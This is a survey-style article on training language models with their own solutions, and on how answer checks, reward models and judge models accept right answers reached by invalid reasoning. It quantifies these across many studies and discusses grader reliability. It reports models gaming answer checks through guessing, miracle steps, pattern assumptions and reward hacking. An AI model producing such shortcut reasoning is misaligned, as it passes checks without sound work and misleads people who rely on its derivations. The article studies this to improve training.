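# Training a model on its own solutions when the reward model accepts wrong reasoning

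## How a model is trained on its own solutions

In language model training, self-improvement means training a model on solutions it wrote itself. Developers use it mainly for mathematics and programming, where a computer can judge the results. The model writes many solutions to each problem, an automatic check accepts some of them, and training makes the model more likely to write solutions like those. The method appeals to developers largely because human-written solutions are scarce and expensive. Its weak point is the check, which usually compares only the final answer with a known one and so can accept a solution that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning.

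*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. The problem expresses the cube root of 2 as a continued fraction, a + 1/(b + 1/(c + …)), with positive whole numbers throughout, and the task is to find b. The model correctly took a = 1, subtracted it from ∛2, and simplified the reciprocal to ∛4 + ∛2 + 1, whose whole-number part is b. It then wrote that this sum is about 3.31758, when it is actually about 3.847. Both numbers start with 3, so the model still reached the correct answer, b = 3. If the task had been to find c, the same error would have led to 3 instead of the correct 1.

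Suppose a model writes this solution during training. A program extracts the final answer, 3, matches it to the answer key and accepts the solution. The whole text then enters the training data, including the incorrect decimal 3.31758, with no label to distinguish it from solutions that got the decimal right. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls such a solution a flawed positive: the final answer is right but some step is invalid. Wang and colleagues call it a false positive, but elsewhere that term also covers accepted solutions whose final result is wrong. Accepting a wrong final result is a separate failure, and "accepted error" is a clearer name for it.

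### One round of the loop, and two ways to train

In Zhang's (2026) *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters wrote eight solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. It chose words with some randomness so that the eight solutions would differ. In one arm of the experiment, a program scored each of the 59,784 solutions by its final number alone, and 46,836 of them, about 78%, matched the answer key. Zhang trained the model on all of these and had the new model write the solutions for the next round. The experiment ran for five rounds.

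This form of the loop is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and its training step is plain imitation of the accepted solutions. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, write the objective as the sum of log π(a|x) over all accepted pairs of a problem x and a solution a, where π(a|x) is the probability that the model writes a when given x. Training adjusts the model to increase this sum. The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), so the objective gives the tokens in "3.31758" the same weight as those in the correct algebra above it. Rejected solutions are not in the sum, so they have no influence on training.

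Most of the accepted solutions come from problems that the model already solves easily. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) sampled 192 solutions to each of 100 counting problems, about a third of which were hard for the model. Only 595 of the 7,961 accepted solutions came from the hard problems.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a model on all of its explanations that ended in the right answer. They assumed these were better than the rest, but warned that "training on bad or irrelevant reasoning prevents generalization". In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) developed the idea into ReST-EM, which samples many solutions per problem, filters them with a right-or-wrong reward and retrains the original model in each round. STaR also showed the model the correct answer to problems it had failed and asked for an explanation. Singh and colleagues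 dropped this step because in early trials it produced many more solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning.

The other form is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, in which an automatic check of the result supplies a reward and training raises the expected reward. The most common algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem the model writes a group of G solutions, and each solution i receives a reward r_i. The algorithm then computes an advantage:

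A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

A positive advantage pushes up the probability of every token in the solution, a negative one pushes it down, and a clipping rule limits how far a single update can go. With a right-or-wrong reward the formula reduces to something simple. If a fraction p of the group is right, each right solution has advantage √((1−p)/p) and each wrong one has −√(p/(1−p)). It makes no difference whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or, as in the runs of Ding and colleagues, 1 and −1, because the division cancels the scale. For a group of eight:

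| Right answers in the group | Advantage of each right solution | Advantage of each wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

Under GRPO, a flawed positive gets the same advantage as a sound solution in the same group. It also lowers the sound solution's advantage. If two of eight solutions are right and one of those two is flawed, the sound one has an advantage of 1.73, but it would have had 2.65 if the check had rejected the flawed one. The advantage is largest for a lone right answer on a hard problem, whether or not its reasoning is sound. When all eight solutions are right, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Flawed positives on problems that the model always gets right are therefore harmless under GRPO, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning still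 trains the model to copy them.

It is unclear how much the choice between the two forms affects accuracy. Xiong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model both ways, and its average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 56.3% with GRPO and 56.1% with a refined version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Chaudhry found a much larger gap on test problems, with 77.8% for GRPO and 66.9% for imitation. Xiong and colleagues drew fresh solutions from the current model throughout training, while Chaudhry, in the main comparison, drew them once, from the untrained model. When Chaudhry resampled over three rounds, imitation recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. Most of the gap therefore has another cause, possibly the signal that GRPO gets from failed solutions. A result about flawed positives in one form may not carry over to the other.

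Developers often combine rejection sampling and reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by reinforcement learning, then rejection sampling and fine-tuning, then more reinforcement learning. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the rejection-sampled set had about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems, and that Alibaba and Xiaomi used similar methods.

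### What accepts a solution

A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a solution. The simplest is the answer check in the examples above, a fixed rule that compares the final answer with a known one. For programs, a test suite does the same job by running the code and comparing its output with the expected output. Both take little compute and their results are hard to dispute, but they need a known answer or a set of tests, and neither examines how the solution reached its result.

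A reward model is a verifier trained to score solutions. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a whole solution ends in the right answer. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such model, Qwen2.5-Math-RM, built for Alibaba's mathematics models. Its training data contained six solutions to each of 618,000 problems. An answer check labelled each solution positive or negative, and the model learned to score the positives above the negatives. Yang and colleagues wanted feedback on reasoning and intermediate steps as well as on the final answer, but the labels depended only on the final answer, so the cube-root solution would have counted as a positive.

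A process reward model scores each step of a solution. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO for such models, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later steps. A low score on the line with 3.31758 would then lower the advantage of every token in that line and the lines before it, even though the final answer is right.

The last kind is a language model, usually called a judge, that reads the solution and writes a verdict. Proofs need something like this because they have no final number to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge on proofs that mathematicians had scored 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), then used its scores as the reward for a model that writes proofs. They moved away from answer checks because "correct answers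 don't guarantee correct reasoning". A judge can also make mistakes. Their first judge could give a flawed proof the right low score while citing problems that did not exist, so they trained a second judge to review its criticisms.

Verifiers often work in sequence. Yang and colleagues had their current best model write many solutions per problem and kept the ones with the right answer. If a problem had no known answer, they chose the most plausible answer by a weighted majority vote among the solutions. The reward model then scored the candidates, the top few went into the training set, and the improved model wrote the next batch. A more recent case is *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for agents that act in the physical world. Its developers drew four solutions per query and passed them through three filters, the first for answer correctness.

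Because the answer check removes wrong answers first, the reward model ranks flawed positives only against other solutions with correct answers. The cube-root solution stays out of the training set only if the reward model scores it below enough sound solutions to the same problem. Training on final-answer labels doesn't require a reward model to distinguish sound from flawed reasoning when both reach the right answer.

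### The claim, and the four premises inside it

Wang and colleagues discuss a pipeline that samples or searches for solutions, filters them by answer, scores them with a reward model, and trains on the best. In one paragraph of their discussion section, they argue that it lets in a notable number of flawed positives. They write that these give no meaningful insight into the reasoning steps, so the model comes to "primarily learn the answers rather than the underlying problem-solving logic", and self-improvement "may fall short of expectations". The introduction to their February 2025 preprint went further, suggesting that the ceiling for self-improvement could be substantially lower than automatic evaluations indicate. In the published version, that sentence is about inference scaling, which means spending more computation on each problem when the model is in use.

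They did not test the claim by training a model. They measured solutions that a reward model or a search procedure picked at test time. Extending those results to training data is an inference, though a natural one, since the main reward model in their experiments was Qwen2.5-Math-RM. The closest they came to a test was comparing two existing 1.5-billion-parameter models on 90 competition problems. The one trained with a variant of GRPO and an answer check had a higher share of flawed solutions among its right answers, 25.9% (7 of 27) against 16.0% (4 of 25), but the two models differ in more than their reward.

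The argument needs four things to be true:

1. The accepted data holds many flawed positives.
2. Selection and further rounds of training do not remove them.
3. Training on them passes on answers or bad steps instead of a method for solving problems.
4. Gains are therefore smaller than they would be with sound data.

Premise 2 could fail even if premise 1 holds. A reward model that usually ranked sound solutions higher would leave fewer flawed ones, and a model that improves from round to round might write fewer of them.

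Whether premise 3 holds probably depends on the kind of flaw. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, the model wrote seven headed steps about a sum over pairs of subsets. Each step describes what a solution would do, none contains a calculation, and the text ends with the correct answer, 245. A model trained on this text could learn little except the answer and perhaps the habit of skipping the work. Nearly all of the cube-root solution, by contrast, is valid and worth imitating. The two kinds of damage would also show up differently on new problems, where a memorised answer neither helps nor harms but a bad habit of calculation carries over.

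According to Premise 4, training on sounder data would produce larger gains. Singh and colleagues reported large gains from data filtered only by an automatic right-or-wrong check, but this does not refute the premise, because sounder data could have produced even larger gains. Testing the premise requires two training runs that differ in the soundness of their data and in as little else as possible. This is hard to arrange because removing flawed positives also leaves fewer examples, and perhaps none for some hard problems.

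Wang and colleagues had a learned reward model in mind, but much of the later evidence comes from loops with an answer check or a test suite. For instance, Zhang, and Ding and colleagues, both test what happens when a stricter verifier is added to an answer check. Such experiments give direct evidence on whether flawed positives do harm in training, but less on how many a reward model would accept or whether it would favour them in its ranking. Each description below therefore includes the kind of verifier used.

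## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning, and how often they occur

Premise 1 is that flawed positives make up a large share of the solutions a verifier accepts. That share depends on the model, the problems, and what graders count as a flaw. In one set of 154 right answers from 2026, 16% were flawed positives under a strict reading of the definition and 1% under a lenient one.

### The definition and its neighbours

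Ding and colleagues write a solution as a list of steps x_1, …, x_n that ends in an answer â, and write a* for the reference answer. The solution is a flawed positive if

â = a*, and at least one step x_t is logically invalid.

A program can check whether the final answer is correct, but identifying an invalid step requires a reader who can follow the mathematics. Ding and colleagues do not specify what makes a step invalid.

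In one of their examples, a solution meets the first condition even though its reasoning is badly wrong. Alice chooses a set A of positive whole numbers. Bob lists every finite set of positive whole numbers whose largest element is in A, and his list has 2,024 sets. The task is to find the sum of the elements of A. Each element a contributes 2^(a−1) sets, because each smaller number can be in or out. Writing 2,024 as a sum of powers of two gives A = {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11}, which adds up to 55. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model counted 2^(a−1) − 1 sets per element instead. It tried {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, and none of them fitted. It then chose the numbers from 1 to 10, although its own figures ruled them out, and got the correct answer because they also add up to 55.

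An accepted error fails the first condition. One cause is a faulty answer key, because a solution that reproduces a wrong reference answer is accepted. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for testing AI models, and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or unphysical.

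Reward hacking is when a model earns reward by exploiting a weakness in how the reward is computed. The term describes a model and its training, whereas a flawed positive is a single text. The wrong decimal in the cube-root solution looks like an ordinary slip. It would be closer to reward hacking if training made such slips more common because the check never penalised them. Model collapse is a separate problem in which models lose quality and variety as they train on model-written text over several generations. It can happen even if every solution is sound, because unusual solutions gradually disappear from the data.

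A model can also recall an answer and then write a valid derivation that had no part in producing it. Researchers call such reasoning unfaithful. The solution is still sound by the definition above, which concerns only the text. This is the right classification for imitation because the model trains only on the text.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "solution hacking" for right answers that come from guessing, numerical search or partial enumeration when the problem is meant to test a derivation. In one example, the task is to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of six consecutive primes until one matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack, but it is not a flawed positive, because a number has only one prime factorisation and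 so a match proves the answer. Their counts therefore overlap with the share of flawed positives but don't measure it.

### Kinds of flaw

Wang and colleagues had annotators look for four kinds of error. One is a jump in reasoning, which leaves out essential steps, as in the solution with seven headings and no calculation. Another is a calculation error, which is a mistake in arithmetic or algebra, such as the decimal 3.31758.

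Most of the flaws that Wang and colleagues found were logical errors, such as a misapplied theorem, a contradiction or an unjustified assumption. In their example, the model had to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when |ax² + bx + c| ≤ 1 for every x from 0 to 1. It assumed that ax² + bx + c equals 1, −1 and 1 at x = 0, ½ and 1, which gives 8x² − 8x + 1 and the right answer, 17. The model checked that this polynomial satisfies the condition but never showed that no other polynomial gives a larger sum.

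A conceptual error is a misreading of the problem or of a definition. One problem defines a number as a tower of 24 copies of 24, each the exponent of the one below, and the task is to find its last digit. The model used a tower of only four copies. Both towers end in 6 because 24 raised to any positive even power ends in 6.

Yuan and colleagues (2025) give a finer classification in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with a reward for right answers only, and sampled four solutions to each of 170 competition problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed an initial list of classes, which four annotators with mathematical training revised after reading the solutions. The final list has six classes, which cover 131 flawed positives.

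| Class | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | The solution divides by x without checking that x ≠ 0, and x turns out to be 2 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | An invalid method happens to produce the right number |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | 21 | The solution tests n = 1, 2, 3 and asserts the pattern for every n |
| Miracle steps | 21 | After confused or invalid work, the right result appears with no derivation |
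| Unverified assumptions | 18 | The solution assumes an equilateral triangle, and the largest triangle is in fact equilateral |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | The solution finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question is about \|x\| |

Their example of a numerical coincidence is to cancel the 6s in 16/64, which leaves the correct value, 1/4. Cancelling is valid for common factors, and 16/64 is indeed (16 × 1)/(16 × 4). The digit 6 is not a factor of either number. It stands for 6 in the numerator and for 60 in the denominator. In general, cancelling the digit b in (10a + b)/(10b + c) leaves a/c, and the two fractions are equal only if

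c = 10ab/(9a + b).

For a = 1 and b = 6, the right-hand side is 60/15 = 4, so the trick works. Of the 324 fractions of this form with nonzero digits and a smaller than b, the trick gives the right value for four: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. An answer check would accept it on those four and reject it on the other 320.

The format of competition answers makes coincidentally correct answers more likely. Contests often ask for m + n instead of the fraction m/n, because a single whole number is easier to mark. Yuan and colleagues mention a solution that finds a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22 but still gives the right final answer, because both pairs of numbers add up to 29.

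Ding and colleagues describe a clear case of a miracle step, although they do not use the term. A problem about the roots of a cubic reduces to k³ − 6k² + 12k − 35 = 0, whose solution is k = 5. Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, wrote 24k instead of 12k. It substituted k = 5 into its wrong equation, got 60 instead of 0, acknowledged the failure twice, and then gave 5 as the final answer. Yuan and colleagues suspect that models memorized such answers in earlier training, and ran a separate probe to test this.

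The class counts are less reliable than the total, because one solution can belong in several classes. In another example from Yuan and colleagues, a model writes down the right pair of functions with no derivation, checks them only for n = 1, and then makes a calculation error that does not matter. This solution fits three of the six classes.

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, measured how much overlap between classes can distort a count, using wrong answers instead of flawed positives. Half of 1,546 failed solutions had evidence for more than one class. Changing only the order in which the classifier tested for the classes moved the share of one class between 26% and 76%. Human readers and the model grader agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was right (κ = 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but hardly at all on whether a failure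 belonged to that class (κ = 0.09). Most of the disagreement came from the instructions. When the same grader model received the humans' exact instructions, its agreement with a second group of human readers rose from 0.15 to 0.64, close to the 0.66 between the two human groups.

### Borderline cases

Graders follow different rules for solutions with small or doubtful flaws. The table applies four sets of rules to the most common cases. Some entries are based on a general rule rather than an explicit statement about the case.

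| Case | Wang and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Yeadon and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missing step | Flawed if the step is essential | Flawed if the result has no valid derivation | Not an error | A hack if the problem tests that step |
| An error that the model later corrects | Sound | Sound | Error | Not a hack |
| A slip that cannot affect the answer | Graders may ignore it if it is minor | Flawed | Error | Not a hack |
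| A true pattern, checked on a few cases and then assumed | Flawed | Flawed | Usually not an error | A hack |

Skipped steps make the biggest difference for models that reason at length and then write a short answer section. Wang and colleagues examined one such model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained on the output of R1, and graded only its answer sections. Of the 69 with the right answer, 2 (2.9%) contained an invalid step, and in both cases the long reasoning before it was correct. A large proportion of the answer sections also left out critical details of the solution. The 2.9% excludes these omissions, although Wang and colleagues counted essential omissions as flaws in ordinary solutions. It is therefore not comparable with their other rates, and it doesn't show that long reasoning nearly removes the problem.

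A skipped step is not an error if any reader could fill it in. For example, a solution can go from 2x = 6 to x = 3 without mentioning the division. But whether a step is obvious depends on the reader. Yuan and colleagues found OpenAI's o4-mini so terse that they could not always assess its solutions, and they suspect that this raised its error count.

The share of right answers with wrong reasoning depends on whether corrected errors and harmless slips count. Yeadon and colleagues graded solutions to 79 physics questions and marked any false claim as an error, even one in an attempt that the model later abandoned. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 contained an error, or 15.6%. In eight of these, the error was in exploratory work or the model corrected it before the conclusion. Without those eight, the share is 10.4%. In seven more, the error was in a supplementary claim that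 the answer did not need, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic mistake too small to change the answer. If those 14 are also excluded as harmless, 2 solutions remain, or 1.3%.

Ding and colleagues leave open whether a corrected error makes a solution flawed. Their formula covers any invalid step, but elsewhere they say that a right answer which depends heavily on long self-correction "could also be regarded as a form of flawed positives". There is a good case for treating solutions with corrected errors as sound in training, since a solution in which the model finds and fixes its own mistake may be worth imitating.

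Harmless errors are harder to classify. Yuan and colleagues counted a solution that proved the result correctly as flawed because it miscalculated one point in an optional check at the end. Most mathematicians would accept that solution. Wang and colleagues allowed their annotators to ignore minor errors that do not affect the answer, but they published the cube-root solution as a flawed positive, perhaps because its wrong decimal would have made the next term wrong.

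The last case in the table, the assumed pattern, accounts for 21 of the 131 flaws that Yuan and colleagues counted. A lenient grader might first drop the 15 irrelevant slips and the 34 neglected preconditions, since the missing conditions turned out to hold, which leaves 82. Dropping the assumed patterns as well leaves 61, fewer than half of the original count. This last reduction is questionable, because testing three cases and generalising fails on other problems, and training on a solution where it happened to succeed does not teach a model to avoid it.

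The length of a solution also affects whether it is counted as flawed. Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance of being invalid. If one invalid step makes a solution flawed, about 10% of ten-step solutions and 40% of fifty-step solutions are flawed. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) instead uses three judge models to score each step 1, 0.5 or 0, and counts a solution as flawed if its average is below 0.8. If one step scores 0 and the rest score 1, a four-step solution is flawed, with an average of 0.75, but a ten-step solution is sound, with an average of 0.9.

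### Counts from 2024 and 2025

Zheng and colleagues published ProcessBench in 2024 to test whether models can find the first wrong step in a solution. It was also an early source of counts of right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Ding and colleagues cite it and a related work as evidence that, in some cases, up to 50% of solutions with right answers contain flawed reasoning. The models that wrote those solutions are now several generations old.

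Wang and colleagues' procedure is the closest to the pipeline in their claim. They used general-purpose Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and mathematics-specialised Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion. The problems were 100 from MATH (high-school competitions), 90 from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and 100 from Omni-MATH (olympiad level). In the main comparisons, a model wrote 256 solutions to each problem and the reward model Qwen2.5-Math-RM picked the one with the highest score. If its answer was right, annotators read the whole solution. The resulting rates therefore describe solutions that a reward model had ranked first among up to 256.

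Flawed positives, which are right answers reached by wrong reasoning, appeared with every model, benchmark and search method tested. For the largest Qwen model, the rate rose with difficulty, from MATH to AIME to Omni-MATH. On AIME, the general-purpose models had much higher rates than the mathematical models, and even the smallest Qwen model had a lower rate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Drawing more samples increased accuracy, but the gap between the answer check and human grading remained.

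Flawed solutions were also longer, averaging 1.6 times the length of all solutions with right answers on MATH and 1.2 times on AIME. Length does not fully explain the effect of difficulty, since Omni-MATH had a higher rate of flawed solutions than AIME even though its flawed solutions were shorter.

The model trained on answer rewards had a higher flawed rate under the same procedure, 25.9% against 16.0%. The comparison rests on so few solutions that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in this direction about 30% of the time if both models had the same underlying rate. Wang and colleagues suggest that the answer reward raised the rate because it gives no feedback on intermediate steps. This is plausible, but these numbers can't confirm it.

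Problems that a model rarely solves are the worst affected. Researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions is judged correct. Wang and colleagues found that solutions counted as correct under pass@k were flawed substantially more often than those the reward model picked. Yuan and colleagues measured the same effect on AIME 2024, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader. Requiring valid reasoning as well as a right answer lowered the pass@1024 of their answer-rewarded model by 31.2 points, to 26.7%. On roughly half of the problems that the model answered correctly at least once in about a thousand attempts, none of its right answers passed the review. This matters for training because GRPO gives the largest rewards to rare right answers on hard problems.

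Ding and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-1.7B to generate solutions to problems from DAPO-Math, an actual training set. They then had Qwen3-32B check the solutions for invalid steps, and it found them in 20% to 40% of those that reached the right answer. The three models had not yet gone through the planned reinforcement learning, so this is the rate at the start of a training loop.

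The researchers also checked a 32-billion-parameter model by hand after ordinary reinforcement learning with answer rewards, using 20 right answers from each of three benchmarks. The reasoning was flawed in four answers on AIME 2024, one on AIME 2025, and ten on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The judge model's rates were 15.5%, 10.9% and 45.7%, respectively. Samples of 20 are very small, but both methods found a much higher rate of flawed reasoning on GPQA-Diamond than on the other two. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, whereas guessing an AIME answer almost never works.

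The best-known counts for stronger models of 2025 come from a deliberately difficult set of problems. Yuan and colleagues selected 32 problems that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but always with flawed reasoning. Four leading models then each wrote one solution per problem, and annotators graded the solutions.

| Model | Flawed solutions among right answers | Share |
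|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4 of 29 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 27 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 11 of 26 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 12 of 25 | 48% |

These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models wrote flawed solutions in general, because the selection favoured problems whose answers are easy to reach by a wrong route. Even so, the stronger models also wrote flawed solutions, and they did so at different rates. The severity of the flaws differed too. One problem was to count the pairs of positive numbers (a, b) with (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. The correct answer is one. Claude found the pair by trial, described some failed alternatives, and declared it unique. GPT-5's mistake was to ignore the possibility of a zero denominator while simplifying.

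### Human and model graders

Reading thousands of solutions by hand takes a lot of work, so most large counts use a model as the grader. Yuan and colleagues compared their grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with human annotators on 859 solutions with right answers. The solutions came from two versions of their small model, one of them trained with a stricter reward. Gemini and the annotators both accepted 462 solutions and both rejected 295. Gemini rejected 93 that the annotators accepted and accepted 9 that they rejected.

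Yuan and colleagues summarise this as 98.1% precision and 83.2% recall, and conclude that Gemini makes very few spurious accusations. But these figures treat sound solutions as the thing to be found. For flawed ones, recall is 295 of 304, or 97%, and precision is 295 of 388, or 76%. In other words, Gemini missed almost no flaws, but about one accusation in four was wrong by the human standard. The effect varies by benchmark:

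| Benchmark | Right answers | Flawed according to humans | Flawed according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 316 | 44 (14%) | 94 (30%) |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 29 (41%) | 36 (51%) |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 107 (45%) | 122 (52%) |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 (53%) | 136 (58%) |
| All | 859 | 304 (35%) | 388 (45%) |

On MATH500, the easiest set, Gemini's count of flawed solutions is more than double the human count. A grader that wrongly rejects a given fraction of sound solutions inflates this count most when most solutions are sound. Even by the human count, a third of this small model's right answers had flawed reasoning, rising to about half on olympiad problems.

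Other judge models also tend to be too strict. On a benchmark that Ding and colleagues built from ProcessBench, Qwen3-4B-Instruct flagged 98% of the flawed positives, but only 69% of the solutions it flagged were actually flawed. It often flagged solutions for trivial matters such as an unsimplified fraction. Qwen3-32B, the judge behind the 20% to 40% figure, did better, with 91% recall and 85% precision, so that figure is probably not far off by the benchmark's standard. None of the judges that Wang and colleagues tried, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, detected flawed positives well on 453 human-graded solutions.

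Most of these judges also see the reference answer. Yeadon and colleagues tested whether that helps, using eight models ranging from the weak Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5. For solutions that reached the right answer but contained an error, giving the judge the reference answer did not improve detection. The share of errors found changed by −8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −20 to +3. Among solutions with right answers, the eight models' average accuracy at telling flawed solutions from sound ones was 0.59 without the reference answer and 0.60 with it, where 0.5 is chance.

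Human graders are a better standard, but they do not always agree. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators graded the same 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and 43% of the time on which step contained the first error. Yuan and colleagues' annotators could consult large models while grading, so their labels are not fully independent of the models' output. Differences of a few percentage points between two shares of flawed solutions therefore mean little unless the same graders applied the same rules to both.

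### Counts on models of 2026

In the largest recent count, Ren and colleagues examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of three judge models flagged as solution hacks 8.2% of the right answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11.0% from Kimi K3, 21.0% from GPT-5.5, 21.2% from Claude Opus 4.7 and 23.7% from Claude Opus 4.8. The highest rate was 44.1%, for GPT-4.1, an older model they included as a weak reference.

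Ren and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the hacks that human experts had found in a sample of 300 solutions. But the panel also flagged 17% of the solutions that the experts considered clean, and when hacks are rare, these false alarms outnumber the misses. If s is the true share of hacks, the panel should flag 0.61s + 0.17(1 − s) of the solutions, which is less than s only if s is above about 30%. By this calculation, GPT-5.5's 21.0% would correspond to a true share of about 9%. This correction is also rough, because the expert sample deliberately included many suspicious solutions. On easy problems the panel flagged only 2.2% of all solutions, so its false-alarm rate there must be far below 17%. The figures could therefore be too high or too low.

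The panel's rules also complicate comparisons between models. For most models, two of three judges had to agree that a solution was a hack. But no judge graded its own solutions, so for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which were on the panel, both remaining judges had to agree. This made their solutions less likely to be counted as hacks, and may explain part of Gemini's low rate.

Difficulty has a clearer effect. Among all solutions, right and wrong, the panel flagged 2.2% on easy problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. For only the strongest current version of each model family, the rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%. PHYBench is an exception, with a rate of only 16% even though it is among the hardest benchmarks in the set. Ren and colleagues suggest this may be because its answers are symbolic formulas, which are harder to guess and test than whole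 numbers. The low rate on PHYBench and the high rate that Ding and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions suggest that developers could lower the share of flawed solutions by choosing training problems with answers that are hard to guess.

Newer model versions mostly took fewer shortcuts. On a common set of problems, the share of hacks fell from 50% to 37% over three versions of GPT, and from 21% to 13% over three versions of Gemini Pro. For Claude Opus, the share fell from 50% to 20% over three versions, then rose to 35% with version 4.8.

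The 24 flawed solutions that Yeadon and colleagues identified are the best recent evidence on invalid steps themselves. The solutions came from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicists graded about three quarters of the 237 solutions, two AI models graded all of them in a structured debate, and the lead author settled disagreements without knowing which side had proposed which label. His decision determined the final label in 16 of the 24 cases. The graders also knew the correct answers, which may have led them to overlook some errors in solutions that reached those answers.

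The argument for the answer itself failed in only two of the 24. Part of one question, about a physical model of a violin, was whether a resonance frequency rises or falls when a player fits a mute. The model argued that the amplitude falls and answered "down". The frequency does fall, but because the mute adds mass. The other question was how many values in a certain spectrum lie below 14. The model wrongly claimed that two of the values are exactly equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so its count was still right.

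The sample is small and covers one subject, but it suggests that flaws undermine the argument less often than they did for the 4-billion-parameter model, where at least half of them did. If a model like GPT-5.5 wrote the solutions for a self-improvement loop, most of its flawed positives might resemble the cube-root solution, which has a valid main argument and a separate error. The case for premise 1 is strongest for small models, hard problems and answers that are easy to guess.

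## Why reward models accept wrong reasoning

A reward model takes the whole solution as input, so unlike an answer check, it could in principle score a solution with wrong reasoning but a correct final answer below a sound one. How well it does this depends largely on its training labels, most of which come from final answers.

### Labels that depend only on the answer

An outcome reward model learns from solutions that an answer check has labelled right or wrong. A common method pairs a right solution with a wrong one and minimises

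−log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)),

where r is the reward model's score, y_w is the solution with the right answer, y_l is the one with the wrong answer, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls as the gap between the two scores grows. A flawed positive can only take the place of y_w, so training raises its score, and no pair ever sets it against a sound solution.

The reward model has no answer key, so it has to predict from the text whether the answer is right. Reasoning still affects the score, because an invalid step makes a wrong answer more likely. The scores of outcome reward models therefore partly reflect reasoning quality, as Uesato and colleagues found in 2022. But the better a reward model gets at recognising right answers, the less its score needs to depend on the steps.

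In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured this for Qwen2.5-Math-RM, the main reward model in Wang and colleagues' experiments. They split each ProcessBench solution into steps, had the model score each step separately, and checked whether the scores revealed the first error. The model got 38.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines finding errors with accepting error-free solutions. It did better than six of the seven process reward models from other developers, but far worse than the best model that Zhang and colleagues trained, which got 78.3. ProcessBench also contains solutions with wrong answers, so the 38.9 does not measure how well the model detects flawed positives.

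### Step labels from sampled continuations

A process reward model needs a label for every step. Human annotators are expensive, so many developers estimate the labels by sampling. They take a solution up to step t, have a model finish it K times, and count how many of the continuations reach the known answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two usual ways to turn that count, c, into a label:

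soft label = c/K

hard label = 1 if c ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise.

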